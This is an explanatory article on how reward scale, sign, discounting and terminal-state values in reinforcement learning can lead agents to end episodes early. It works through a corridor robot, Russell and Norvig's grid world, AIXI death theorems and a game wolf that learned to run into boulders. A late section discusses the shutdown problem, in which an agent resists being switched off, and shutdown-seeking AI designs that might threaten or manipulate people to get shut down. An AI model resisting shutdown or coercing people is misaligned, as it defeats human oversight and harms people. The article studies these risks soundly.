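# How large penalties and sparse rewards shape reinforcement learning policies, including self-termination

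## Rewards, returns and the value of an episode's end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a maze, a video game or a robot's surroundings. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and language models.

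An agent receives only numerical rewards and has no access to its designer's intent, so the size and sign of those rewards determine what it learns to do. For example, an agent that receives a small penalty on every step and a reward at a distant goal may learn to drive into the nearest hole, because doing so ends the episode and stops the penalties. This is called self-termination, a learned policy of ending the episode early when the agent could have continued. Other agents stand still, walk into a penalty, or circle a minor reward and never reach the goal. Much of this behavior follows from how rewards are summed and from the convention used to value the end of an episode.

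### A robot looking for a door

A robot in a long corridor might have one door 5 steps to its left and another 50 steps to its right. Reaching the left door brings a reward of 1, and reaching the right door brings a reward of 3. Every other step brings zero, and going through either door ends the episode.

The state is the robot's position (in general, everything about the situation that affects what happens next). The actions are a step left and a step right. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It has to cover every state because moves can go wrong. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) describes a robot on a small teaching grid that moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, so a fixed list of moves could leave it in the wrong place. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards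 together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks.

The return is the sum of rewards from a moment onward, usually a discounted one:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives on step n is multiplied by $\gamma^{n-1}$. Gao gives two reasons for discounting: people prefer to have the same reward sooner, and the future may never arrive, so γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of never reaching the next state. Discounting is also mathematically convenient, because an endless stream of bounded rewards has a finite discounted sum when γ is below 1. Without discounting, the total may be infinite, and comparing two infinite totals doesn't help in choosing between policies.

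With γ = 0.99, the far door is better: the walk to it has a return of $3 \times 0.99^{49}$, about 1.83, while the walk to the near door has a return of $0.99^4$, about 0.96. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.017 for the far door and 0.66 for the near door, so the near door is better by a factor of almost forty. The two doors have equal returns when γ is about 0.976. Because the better choice changes while the rewards stay the same, a statement about what a reward makes an agent do is incomplete without the discount factor.

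Value is the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. At γ = 0.99, the robot's starting position has a value of 1.83 under the policy "always go right" and 0.96 under "always go left".

### What an ending is worth

The corridor task is episodic, meaning it consists of separate runs that each end, like games of chess. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, define continuing tasks as those where the interaction is ongoing and can't be divided into episodes. They recommend treating a task as continuing when resets are unavailable, when the agent controls them, or when the rewards after a reset matter as much as those before it. Controlling a chemical plant is a natural example of a continuing task.

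An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state. To use one formula for tasks that end and tasks that don't, textbooks treat the terminal state as an absorbing state, where every action leads back to the same state and gives a reward of zero. The robot that takes the near door then receives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, followed by zeros forever, so the sum is the same whether it includes only the first five rewards or all of them.

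This looks like bookkeeping, but it sets a price. The value of a terminal state is zero, and every alternative to ending competes against that zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, note that many algorithms for learning from demonstrations assign the zero implicitly. They also write out what the return at the final step would be if the absorbing state carried some other reward $r_a$:

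$$R_T = r_T + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, an $r_a$ of −0.1 lowers the value of ending the episode by 9.9. Every reward design implies a value for $r_a$, even if the designer never considered it.

Most current reinforcement learning algorithms use temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of a state towards a target, the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If the next state is terminal, a single branch in the code sets the target to the reward alone, which treats the terminal state's value as zero. Kobayashi (2023) argues in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* that this zero is neutral only if rewards average zero, which they seldom do. Ending the episode counts as a loss when ordinary steps bring positive rewards, because continuing would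 have brought more than zero, and as a gain when they bring negative rewards, even if the episode ended because a robot fell over.

Reaching a time limit differs from reaching a terminal state. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes runs that hit a maximum length as segments of full episodes, since the agent never entered a terminal state. If a time limit stops a robot halfway down a corridor, the robot could still have received rewards by continuing, but code that treats the cutoff as a terminal state sets the value of those future rewards to zero.

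### Scaling rewards and shifting them

Designers often adjust all rewards at once, either by multiplying them by a positive constant (the reward scale) or by adding the same constant to the reward at every step (a reward shift).

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change the ranking of policies, because every return is multiplied by that constant too. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions*, from a course on reinforcement learning, use this to rescale a task whose rewards lie between 0 and some maximum $R_{max}$. Multiplying the rewards by $(1-\gamma)/R_{max}$ puts every value between 0 and 1 and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Making only the penalties ten times larger, however, can change the ranking.

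Shifting is where the trouble starts. Adding b to every step adds $b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots$ to the return. In a continuing task the series never stops, and it sums to

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

for every policy alike, so the ranking survives. In an episode of T steps the series stops after T terms and sums to

$$\frac{b\,(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding a constant b to the reward at every step changes the return of an episode of length T by b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) (or simply bT if γ = 1). This amount depends on the policy, because the policy affects T. A negative b lowers the return of long episodes more than that of short ones, while a positive b raises it more. The change is the same for every policy only if they all produce episodes of the same length.

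Lowering every step's reward by 0.1 is enough to reverse the robot's choice. All the figures here use γ = 0.99.

| Rewards | Near door, 5 steps | Far door, 50 steps | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 1.83 | Far |
| All rewards × 10 | 9.61 | 18.33 | Far |
| Every step lowered by 0.1, episode ends at the door | 0.47 | −2.12 | Near |
| Every step lowered by 0.1, deduction continues forever | −9.04 | −8.17 | Far |

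The deduction lowers the short walk's return by 0.49 and the long walk's by 3.95, which more than erases the far door's original lead of 0.87. A deduction of about 0.025 per step would have been enough to erase it. In the last row both policies lose exactly 10, so the gap between them is again 0.87.

Raising every reward by 0.1 has the opposite effect. The near door now has a return of 1.45 and the far door 5.78, but pacing up and down the corridor forever has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the best policy is to use neither door. A push towards prolonging the episode that comes from the sign of the rewards, rather than from the task, is called a survival bias. The opposite push, towards ending the episode, is called a termination bias.

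De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, state the general rule that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it optimal to terminate as quickly as possible, while adding a large enough one makes it optimal to avoid termination. The size of the effect also depends on how episode lengths compare with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here. Over 500 steps, a shift of $b$ per step adds more than 99% of the $b/(1-\gamma)$ it would add over an endless episode. It therefore changes the returns of 500-step and 1,000-step episodes by almost the same amount, but those of 5-step and 50-step episodes by very different amounts.

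The same paper fixes this by giving the terminal state a value of $-b/(1-\gamma)$ instead of zero, where b is the amount subtracted from each step. This equals the discounted sum of all the deductions the agent would avoid by ending the episode, so it gains nothing by avoiding them. For the robot, this value is −10 when the episode ends. Discounted back to the start, it is −9.51 for the near door and −6.05 for the far one. Adding the discounted deductions along the way brings the total to −10 for both.

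De Asis and colleagues reach this through potential-based reward shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such additions preserve the optimal policies. A constant Φ of $b/(1-\gamma)$ adds exactly −b per step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that for this guarantee to hold in an episodic task, whatever is left of Φ at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. The usual way to ensure this is to set Φ to zero at every terminal state, which makes the addition on the last step $-b/(1-\gamma)$ instead of −b. Designers who shift rewards and leave the terminal value at zero omit this final adjustment.

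According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling, or a redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leaves the action's expected reward unchanged.

Adding an offset to the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged only when episodes don't terminate. Kobayashi makes the claim in passing without this condition, but Kobayashi's own experiment shows why it is needed. The task was to balance the same double pendulum in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with an offset that made the rewards either always positive or always negative. Training lasted 2,000 episodes, with 12 random seeds per condition. With the value at termination set to zero, as is usual, one learning algorithm averaged a return of 8,662 with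 positive rewards and 35.5 with negative ones (evidently measured on the original scale). A second algorithm averaged 5,501 and 35.6.

### Four common reward designs

A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, such as reaching the goal. The robot's original rewards are sparse. A step penalty is a negative reward at every time step, like the deduction of 0.1. A survival bonus is a positive reward for every step the episode continues. A terminal penalty is a single negative reward given when the episode ends in failure, such as −5 if the robot falls down a stairwell.

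Designs that look unlike can amount to the same task. De Asis and colleagues use two versions of a 10 × 10 grid with the start in one corner and the exit in the opposite one. Their "painful" version has a reward of −1 per step, and their "sparse" version has 0 per step and 1 on arrival, both with γ = 0.9. An agent that arrives after T steps has a return of $-10 + 10 \times 0.9^T$ in the first and $0.9^{T-1}$ in the second. The first is therefore always nine times the second, minus ten, and the two rank every policy identically, including those that never arrive. (They can still differ in how fast an agent learns.)

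A step penalty and a sparse reward both favour short routes when γ < 1, but only the step penalty does when γ = 1, because the sparse reward is then worth 1 whenever the agent arrives. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the general form for an episode whose only reward is 1 for success at the end. If the episode ends after T steps, the discounted return is $\gamma^T$ for a success and zero for a failure. Discounting therefore trades reliability against speed. At γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time after 5 steps has an expected return of 0.57, and one that succeeds 90% of the time after 50 steps has 0.54. A designer who cares only about the chance of success can set γ to 1 or fix the length of the episode.

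Discounting also gives the agent a reason to delay a terminal penalty. Suppose a balancing robot receives −1 when it falls and zero otherwise. At γ = 0.99, a fall on step 10 gives a return of −0.91 and a fall on step 100 gives −0.37, so staying up longer is better. Without discounting, both returns are −1, and the agent has no reason to delay a fall unless some policy avoids falling altogether. A survival bonus of 1 per step favours staying up at any γ above zero.

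Spreading a terminal reward over every time step can unintentionally change which behavior it encourages. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), a study of agents trained to control ventilators, considers this approach and warns that it typically leads an agent to prefer longer episodes. The study's reward for ventilator-free days avoids the problem because it shrinks to zero as episodes lengthen. Its mortality reward does not shrink, and the paper describes it as unsuitable for use at every step.

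### The optimal policy and the learned one

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The task's transitions, rewards, terminal value and γ determine which policies are optimal, independently of training. A learned policy is what the algorithm has arrived at so far from its experience, and it can differ from an optimal policy for a long time or permanently.

Under the robot's original rewards, the far door is optimal. Before training, the robot steps left or right at random. From its starting point, the chance of reaching the far door before the near one is 5/55, or one in eleven, so the first run most likely ends at the near door. The algorithm then raises its estimate for going left, the robot goes left more often, and the chance of reaching the far door drops to almost nothing. After a thousand runs, an observer would see the robot always take the near door, just as it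 would under the deduction of 0.1 per step, where the near door is optimal.

In the first case, the reward is fine, and the robot can learn the other route through more exploration or a few demonstrations. In the second, more exploration would only make the robot more likely to choose the near door, so the designer has to change the reward or the terminal value.

One can often tell whether an unwanted policy comes from a failure of learning or from the rewards themselves by coding the preferred behaviour by hand and calculating its return under the training rewards. If that return is higher than the learned policy's, the agent has failed to find a better policy. If it is lower, the rewards favour the learned policy over the preferred behaviour. In large environments, where nobody can compute the optimal policy, finding a better policy proves that the learned one is not optimal, but failing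 to find one is only weak evidence that it is.

Kobayashi's pendulum experiment shows how easily a failure of learning can be confused with a policy that is optimal for the reward. Kobayashi attributes the collapse under negative rewards to the algorithm settling on a local solution. But if every step has a negative reward and the reward is zero after a fall, falling quickly may well be the best policy available. In that case, both algorithms solved the task defined by the shifted rewards.

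## When ending the episode is the optimal policy

Falling at once was the best policy for Kobayashi's pendulum only if ending the episode immediately earned a higher return than carrying on could.

### The break-even condition

Suppose someone locks the near door in the robot's corridor, and there is an open stairwell beside the robot's starting point. Falling in ends the episode with a terminal penalty P. The far door is N steps away, each step costs c, and at the end of the walk the door opens with probability p, which brings a reward of R. The episode then ends either way. Without discounting, falling has a return of −P and walking has an expected return of pR − cN, so the robot should fall if

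$$pR - cN < -P$$

Equivalently, falling is optimal when P < cN − pR, meaning that the penalty for falling is smaller than the expected net loss from walking. With c = 0.1, N = 50, R = 3 and a door that always opens (p = 1), the robot loses 5 and gains 3 by walking, so falling is optimal for any penalty below 2.

With discounting, the reward at the end of the walk shrinks by $\gamma^{N-1}$ and the step costs form a geometric series. The fall is then optimal if

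$$\gamma^{N-1}pR - \frac{c\,(1-\gamma^N)}{1-\gamma} < -P$$

The last two columns below give the break-even penalty for c = 0.1 and R = 3. Any smaller penalty makes falling the better choice.

| Length of walk | Chance that the door opens | No discounting | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 1 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 50 steps | 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.03 |
| 500 steps | 1 | 47.00 | 9.91 |
| 5,000 steps | 1 | 497.00 | 10.00 |

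Discounting can raise or lower the break-even penalty because it shrinks both the distant reward and the distant costs. In the first row, the reward shrinks by slightly more than the costs do, so falling becomes a little more attractive. In the second row, the expected reward before discounting is only half as large, so the costs shrink by more than the reward does and falling becomes less attractive.

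Discounting limits the break-even penalty for falling. However far away the door is, the discounted sum of the step penalties never exceeds c/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. If the penalty for falling is greater than 10, the robot gets a higher return by pacing the corridor forever than by falling. Without discounting, there is no limit. Walking forever with any step penalty has a return of minus infinity, so a long enough walk is worse than a fall with any finite penalty.

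The ceiling also settles whether to put the fall off. Waiting k steps and then falling has a return of

$$-\frac{c\,(1-\gamma^k)}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^k P$$

which is lower than −P if P is below c/(1 − γ) and higher if P is above it. A robot with no prospect of a reward should therefore fall immediately or never.

Many tasks have no fixed length, only some chance of success on each step. If that chance is h and there is no discounting, the agent needs 1/h steps on average, so continuing until it succeeds has an expected return of R − c/h. Ending the episode is better if

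$$c > h\,(R + P)$$

One more step costs c and has a chance h of turning a loss of P into a gain of R. With R = 3, P = 1 and c = 0.1, continuing breaks even at h = 0.025, or one success in 40 steps on average. When rewards are sparser, a smaller step penalty is enough to make quitting optimal.

In all these formulas, the value used for continuing must be that of the best policy that continues. A clumsy robot may have a 0.01 chance of success now and a 0.2 chance after more practice. Quitting has a higher expected return than its current policy but a lower one than the policy it could learn. Agents learn to quit in such cases even though continuing would be better.

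### The 4×3 grid world

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives the standard example of this trade-off. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square walled off. Two squares are exits, one worth +1 and the other −1, and entering either ends the episode.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
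|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

In this teaching grid, which Gao also uses, the agent can move up, down, left or right. A move slips to each side with probability 0.1, and an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. If moves were reliable, the sequence up, up, right, right, right would reach the +1, but with slipping it succeeds with a probability of only about 0.33.

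Every square other than the exits has the same reward r, and rewards are not discounted, so the return is the value of the exit plus r for each move. An agent that takes ten moves to reach the +1 at r = −0.04 has a return of 0.6. Russell and Norvig vary r and keep everything else fixed. The table gives their ranges for r (from the third edition) and the probability that an agent following each policy from the start reaches the +1, calculated from the slip probabilities.

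| Reward per step | Optimal policy | Episodes that end at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits | None, since episodes never end |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk of entering the −1 | 100% |
| −0.04 | Takes the safer route to the +1 | 98.6% |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to the +1 and risks the −1 | 97.3% |
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even the −1 | 11.0% |

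Three squares near the −1 account for most of the differences. At (3,2), in column 3 and row 2, the −1 is immediately to the right. When the penalty per step is almost zero, the optimal action there is to push left into the wall. Most of these moves leave the agent where it is, but a slip can only carry it up or down, never into the −1. At (4,1), directly under the −1, the agent pushes down against the edge of the grid until a slip takes it left. Both manoeuvres waste many moves, so they are worthwhile only if the step penalty is small.

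At r = −0.04, the agent now goes up from (3,2), accepting a 10% chance of slipping into the −1. But from (3,1), one square below, it still goes left and all the way around the wall rather than up through (3,2). Hahsler's *MDP* gives the value of going left as 0.651 and of going up as 0.633. The margins are similarly small at (3,2), where going up is worth 0.700 and pushing left into the wall 0.681, and at (4,1), where going left is worth 0.428 and pushing down 0.410.

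With margins this small, slight changes in the step reward r change the optimal policy. Solving the grid's equations shows that the shortcut from (3,1) becomes optimal once r falls below −0.0448. Once r falls below −0.0850, the agent also heads for the shortcut from (2,1), which is between the start and (3,1).

Two of the printed boundaries are slightly off. The same equations give −1.6497 instead of −1.6284 for the lowest boundary, and −0.4526 instead of −0.4278 for the lower end of the "shortest route" range, below which the agent in the corner at (4,1) goes straight up into the −1. The boundaries at −0.0850 and −0.0221 are correct. Gao uses the printed −1.6284 but, for values below that, shows the agent at (3,2) still heading for the +1 on the grounds that this is better on average, which is true only down to −1.6497.

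### The cheaper of two losses

The square beside the −1 is the clearest example of why an agent would walk into a penalty. If moves never slipped, an agent at (3,2) could enter the −1 in one move or reach the +1 in two. The longer route takes one more step but ends with a reward 2 points higher, so the agent is better off entering the −1 only when each step subtracts more than 2 points.

Slips change the figures but not the reasoning. The odds and average lengths of the two plans are:

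| Plan at (3,2) | Ends at +1 | Ends at −1 | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, towards the +1 | 87.7% | 12.3% | 2.33 |
| Right, into the −1 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 1.38 |

Going up yields 1.57 more from the exits on average but takes 0.95 more moves, so the two plans have equal expected returns when the step reward is −1.65 (1.57 / 0.95). With a step reward of −2, going up has an expected return of −3.90 and going right −3.57, so going right to the −1 exit loses less.

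The starting square is four moves from the −1 and five from the +1, so the agent heads for the −1 from the start if the step penalty is large enough. Under the optimal policy, the share of episodes that end at the +1 falls from 81% at r = −1.5 to 21% at r = −1.6. The competing policies have almost equal returns near this boundary but behave very differently, so a designer who watched only the average return while adjusting the step penalty would see nothing unusual.

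When r is negative and there is no discounting, the optimal policy depends only on the size of the step penalty relative to the gap between the two exit rewards. It doesn't matter whether the worse exit's reward is negative. Every sensible policy then eventually reaches one of the exits, so adding 10 to both rewards would raise every such policy's return by 10. Exits worth 11 and 9 would therefore produce the same behaviour as exits worth +1 and −1. Once the step penalty exceeds about 82% of the gap, the agent at (3,2) heads for the worse exit.

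A designer can stop the agent from taking the −1 exit by widening the gap between the two exit rewards or by reducing the step penalty. At a step reward of −2, the gap has to exceed about 2.42 instead of 2, so raising the good exit to 1.5 or lowering the bad one to −1.5 is enough. Both methods work because the agent's choice depends on the ratio of the gap to the step penalty.

An agent's alternatives may also be much worse than walking to the +1. Hahsler simulated 1,000 episodes of a randomly chosen fixed policy at r = −0.04, stopping each after 100 moves. The policy never reached an exit, so every episode had a return of −4. Walking directly into the −1 would be clearly better, even under the mild step penalty that makes the +1 optimal.

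### Positive rewards, discounting and deadlines

When r is positive, the return grows for as long as the agent stays on the grid. Any policy that never exits has an infinite return, and Russell and Norvig point out that all such policies are equally good. At most squares any move is optimal, but beside an exit the agent has to choose a move that has no chance of taking it into the exit.

In the textbook, a policy that is certain to reach a terminal state is called proper. Undiscounted returns are safe to compare among proper policies, but improper policies can make the standard algorithms for computing optimal policies fail.

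Discounting makes the totals finite and raises the step reward needed to make staying better than exiting. Staying forever is then worth r/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 it is better than taking the +1 only if r is above 0.01. An agent with a survival bonus of 0.005 per step would still take the +1, because staying forever is worth only 0.5. The rule that any positive step reward makes the agent avoid both exits therefore applies only to the undiscounted grid.

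For negative step rewards, the same calculation shows when entering the −1 is better than wandering forever. At γ = 0.99, this is true whenever the step penalty exceeds 0.01. The penalty in the basic example, 0.04, is four times that. If the +1 were walled off, the optimal policy would be to walk into the −1 from anywhere on the grid, because even from the farthest square, doing so would lose less reward than wandering forever.

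A deadline also changes the optimal policy, because the best action in a given state then depends on how much time remains. Russell and Norvig consider an agent at (3,1) with three moves left, after which nothing counts. It must go up immediately to have any chance of reaching the +1, while an agent with 100 moves left has time to take the long way round. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't follow such a policy exactly.

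### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves general versions of these results for AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI starts without knowing its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates the weights as it gains experience, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI because the calculation never finishes. A companion agent, AIμ, knows the true environment, μ, from the start and only has to choose the best actions.

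After each action, these agents receive a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Ordinarily, the probabilities of all possible percepts add up to 1. In AIXI, they can add up to less, because some programs run forever without producing further output, and no general method can identify those programs in advance. Mathematicians call this incomplete set of probabilities a semimeasure.

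Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. An agent of this kind chooses each action on the basis of a history that ends in a percept. If no percept arrives, it has nothing to act on and never acts again. The probability of dying after an action is therefore

$$L = 1 - \sum_e \mu(e \mid \text{history and action})$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e. If an action leads to one percept with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability of death.

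A more familiar model of death is an absorbing state with a fixed reward. By Theorem 5, the two models are equivalent if that reward is zero. For any environment with missing probability, one can build a second environment that assigns the missing probability to a death percept that has zero reward and repeats forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments.

The proof follows from the definition of a policy's value as a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its discount and its probability. The second environment only adds terms with a reward of zero, so the sum doesn't change. In the example above, suppose the two percepts bring rewards of 1 and 0.5. The expected next reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, whether one leaves out the remaining 0.1 probability or multiplies it by zero.

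Death therefore has a value of zero, like a terminal state in ordinary training code, even though no one explicitly assigned it that value.

### When AIμ avoids death and when it seeks it

The next two theorems concern an agent that can take an action leading to certain, immediate death. This action has a value of zero because no reward follows it. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting choice.

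Theorem 7 covers rewards that are never negative. No action can then have a negative value, and by assumption at least one has a nonzero value, which must be positive. The fatal action has a value of zero, so AIμ doesn't take it.

Theorem 8 shows that when rewards are always negative, every action that leaves some chance of survival has a negative value. A fatal action has a value of zero, which is higher, so AIμ takes one whenever it exists.

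In the setting Martin and colleagues study, the value of death stays at zero, like that of a terminal state in an episodic task. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. They find this surprising because in the usual setting, where percept probabilities add up to 1, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect which policy is best.

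Both theorems are narrower than their informal descriptions, "self-preserving" and "suicidal", might suggest. Theorem 7 rules out only an action that kills the agent for certain on the current step. Suppose AIμ, with a discount factor of 0.8, can either get a reward of 1 now and die on the next step, or get 0.1 per step forever. The first option is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so the agent chooses the larger immediate reward and dies, even though its rewards are never negative.

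Theorem 8 applies only when every reward is strictly negative. An agent that could receive zero reward forever would gain nothing by dying, because dying is also worth zero. Neither theorem applies when rewards have mixed signs, such as a step penalty with a positive reward at a goal. The optimal choice then depends on whether the expected return from continuing is above or below zero, which is the break-even condition with P = 0.

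### From ideal agents to trained ones

AIμ is given the true environment, including which actions are fatal. AIXI has to estimate this from experience, and it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI therefore assigns more and more probability to being safe as it survives. They compare the probability it assigns to the true, risky environment with the probability it assigns to a version of that environment where percepts always arrive. Each time AIXI survives a step with a 10% risk of death, the ratio of the first probability to the second falls by a tenth. After 20 such steps, the ratio is about 12% of its original value, although each step still carries a 10% risk.

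In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the probability of death falls to zero along the course of action it follows, but its estimate for other actions may remain high. For example, if one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, an AIXI that never jumps gathers no evidence about jumping, so it can continue to assign that action a high probability of death.

In practice, reinforcement learning agents don't have this problem during training, because the learning algorithm continues after the episode ends. It records the last action and its reward, updates its estimates and starts another episode. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times and learn to estimate the value of falling accurately. In this respect, a trained agent is closer to AIμ than to AIXI, at least for the kinds of ending it has often experienced.

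The sign argument itself carries over directly, because it requires only that the agent maximise a sum of rewards and that no rewards follow the end of the episode. Kobayashi's pendulum results are what we would expect from Theorems 7 and 8, but the results don't prove that falling was optimal.

The theorems can't predict whether a particular agent will find the policy they describe. AIμ compares all policies without trying any of them, whereas a trained agent may settle on the first exit it finds, like the robot at the near door. Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect all agents to conform to their analysis, and that computable agents may behave differently.

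AIμ and a trained robot also differ in what counts as an ending. For AIμ, death is anything that stops percepts from arriving. For the robot, the relevant endings are those that stopped the rewards during training, such as a fall or a collision. A robot that has learned from negative rewards to throw itself down a stairwell has not necessarily learned to seek a power cut, which never occurred in training and which it may be unable to recognise. The theorems describe an agent that works out the consequences of every action from its model of the world, which a neural network trained to map camera images to motor commands may not do.

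### Agents designed to seek shutdown

Some researchers have proposed using the effect to address the shutdown problem, in which an intelligent agent that gains from continuing to run has a reason to resist being switched off. Martin and colleagues suggest using the reward range as a control, since it determines whether AIμ seeks or avoids death. An agent with negative rewards would have no reason to resist termination.

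They also describe such a design as a possible tripwire, a safeguard that stops a system when it becomes dangerously capable. Earlier tripwires require designers to specify a forbidden condition and enforce it against an agent that may be clever enough to get around it. This design would need no such condition, because an agent too weak to destroy itself would keep working, and one that became capable enough would terminate itself instead of improving itself further.

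Under the break-even condition, this proposal has a gap. An agent terminates itself when it finds a way to do so that yields a higher return than continuing, which may happen well before or well after it becomes dangerous. A program with access to its own off switch needs very little skill to shut itself down, while one running on well-protected hardware might first need to become very capable. Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a death-seeking agent would be a safety risk. They see providing a relatively safe means of self-destruction as a significant design challenge.

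In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would have less reason than others to protect itself or accumulate resources. If it tried to reach the off switch without permission, its operators would learn that it had acquired dangerous abilities.

The main objection is that the system might manipulate or frighten people into switching it off. Suppose the operators promise to shut it down after it completes a long and useful task. Threatening someone or causing damage might get it shut down sooner, and the harm to other people doesn't affect its return unless the designers have included that harm in the reward. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their approach can overcome this objection. Giving the system its own off switch would remove its reason to make threats, but also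 its reason to do the task.

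## How agents learn to quit when success is rare

An unskilled agent may learn to quit a task it could have solved with more practice, and once it starts quitting, it gets less practice.

### The wolf and the boulder

The best-known case comes from a computer game in which a wolf hunts sheep. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, lists the rewards as +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a boulder, which kills the wolf, and −0.1 for each second without a catch. The designers found that the wolf got worse at catching sheep as training went on and had learned to run into a boulder instead. The story went viral in China, where many people saw their own burnout in the wolf.

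A 30-second chase costs 3 points in time penalties. If it ends in a catch with probability p, its expected return is 10p − 3, while running straight into a boulder has a return of −1. The chase is better only if

$$10p - 3 > -1$$

so the wolf needs a better than 20% chance of a catch. The required chance depends heavily on how long a chase takes:

| Length of chase | Time penalties | Chance of a catch must exceed |
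|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0% |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 20% |
| 60 seconds | 6 | 50% |
| 110 seconds | 11 | 100% (chasing never pays) |

These figures are for a boulder right beside the wolf and chases that always take the full time. If the boulder is 5 seconds away, the wolf loses 1.5 points by running into it, and the 30-second threshold falls to 15%. If successful chases take only 10 seconds and failed ones take 30, the threshold is about 17%.

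An untrained wolf moves more or less at random. If it catches a sheep in 5% of its 30-second chases, a chase returns −2.5 points on average, and the boulder is the better choice. With the same rewards, a practised wolf that succeeds in 90% of chases averages 6 points per chase, so chasing is far better than the boulder.

### How the quitting loop works

The beginner's disadvantage can become permanent because the agent's own behaviour determines what data the algorithm receives:

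1. The wolf chases sheep clumsily. It collects time penalties on every chase and almost never gets the 10 points.
2. The algorithm's estimate of the value of chasing falls to about −2.5.
3. The wolf sometimes blunders into a boulder, and the algorithm estimates the value of doing so at about −1.
4. The algorithm makes the wolf head for a boulder more often.
5. The wolf chases less, so it gets less practice and the data contain even fewer catches. The estimate for chasing stays low.

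This can cut practice off altogether, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the wolf starts with a catch rate of 5% and gains one percentage point with every 100 chases, so it needs 1,500 chases to reach the break-even rate of 20%. It chases in half of its first 200 episodes, and that share halves every 200 episodes. The wolf makes 100 chases, then 50, then 25 and so on, so however long training lasts, it never makes more than 200 chases in total and its catch rate never exceeds 7%.

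If the designers make it chase in at least 10% of episodes, however, it completes its 1,500 chases after about 14,000 episodes. Chasing then has the higher return, and the algorithm starts to favour it. Longer training can therefore correct learned quitting, but only if the agent keeps trying the task often enough to improve.

Longer training apparently taught the wolf to catch the sheep. The evidence is a video in which one of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said that the main problem was too few training iterations and that the wolf improved when the designers increased the number. The initial training ran for 20,000 iterations, according to ChinAI's English summary of a Chinese news article. If the designers didn't change the rewards, the wolf's improvement means that hitting the boulder was never the optimal choice, only a better one than chasing the sheep badly.

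### The agent that walked out of the room

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, retells a similar story from a coworker who was training an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Because negative rewards were plentiful and the positive reward was hard to reach, the agent learned to walk out quickly and finish with zero reward. Irpan cautions that the story is second-hand and that he hasn't seen a video of it.

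Leaving was optimal under the break-even condition if even the best route to the goal had a negative expected return. We can't tell whether this was true, or whether leaving was only better than anything the agent had tried, without knowing the sizes of the rewards and the distance to the goal. Irpan lists the case among badly defined rewards, but his explanation that the positive reward was too hard to achieve could equally describe a failure of learning.

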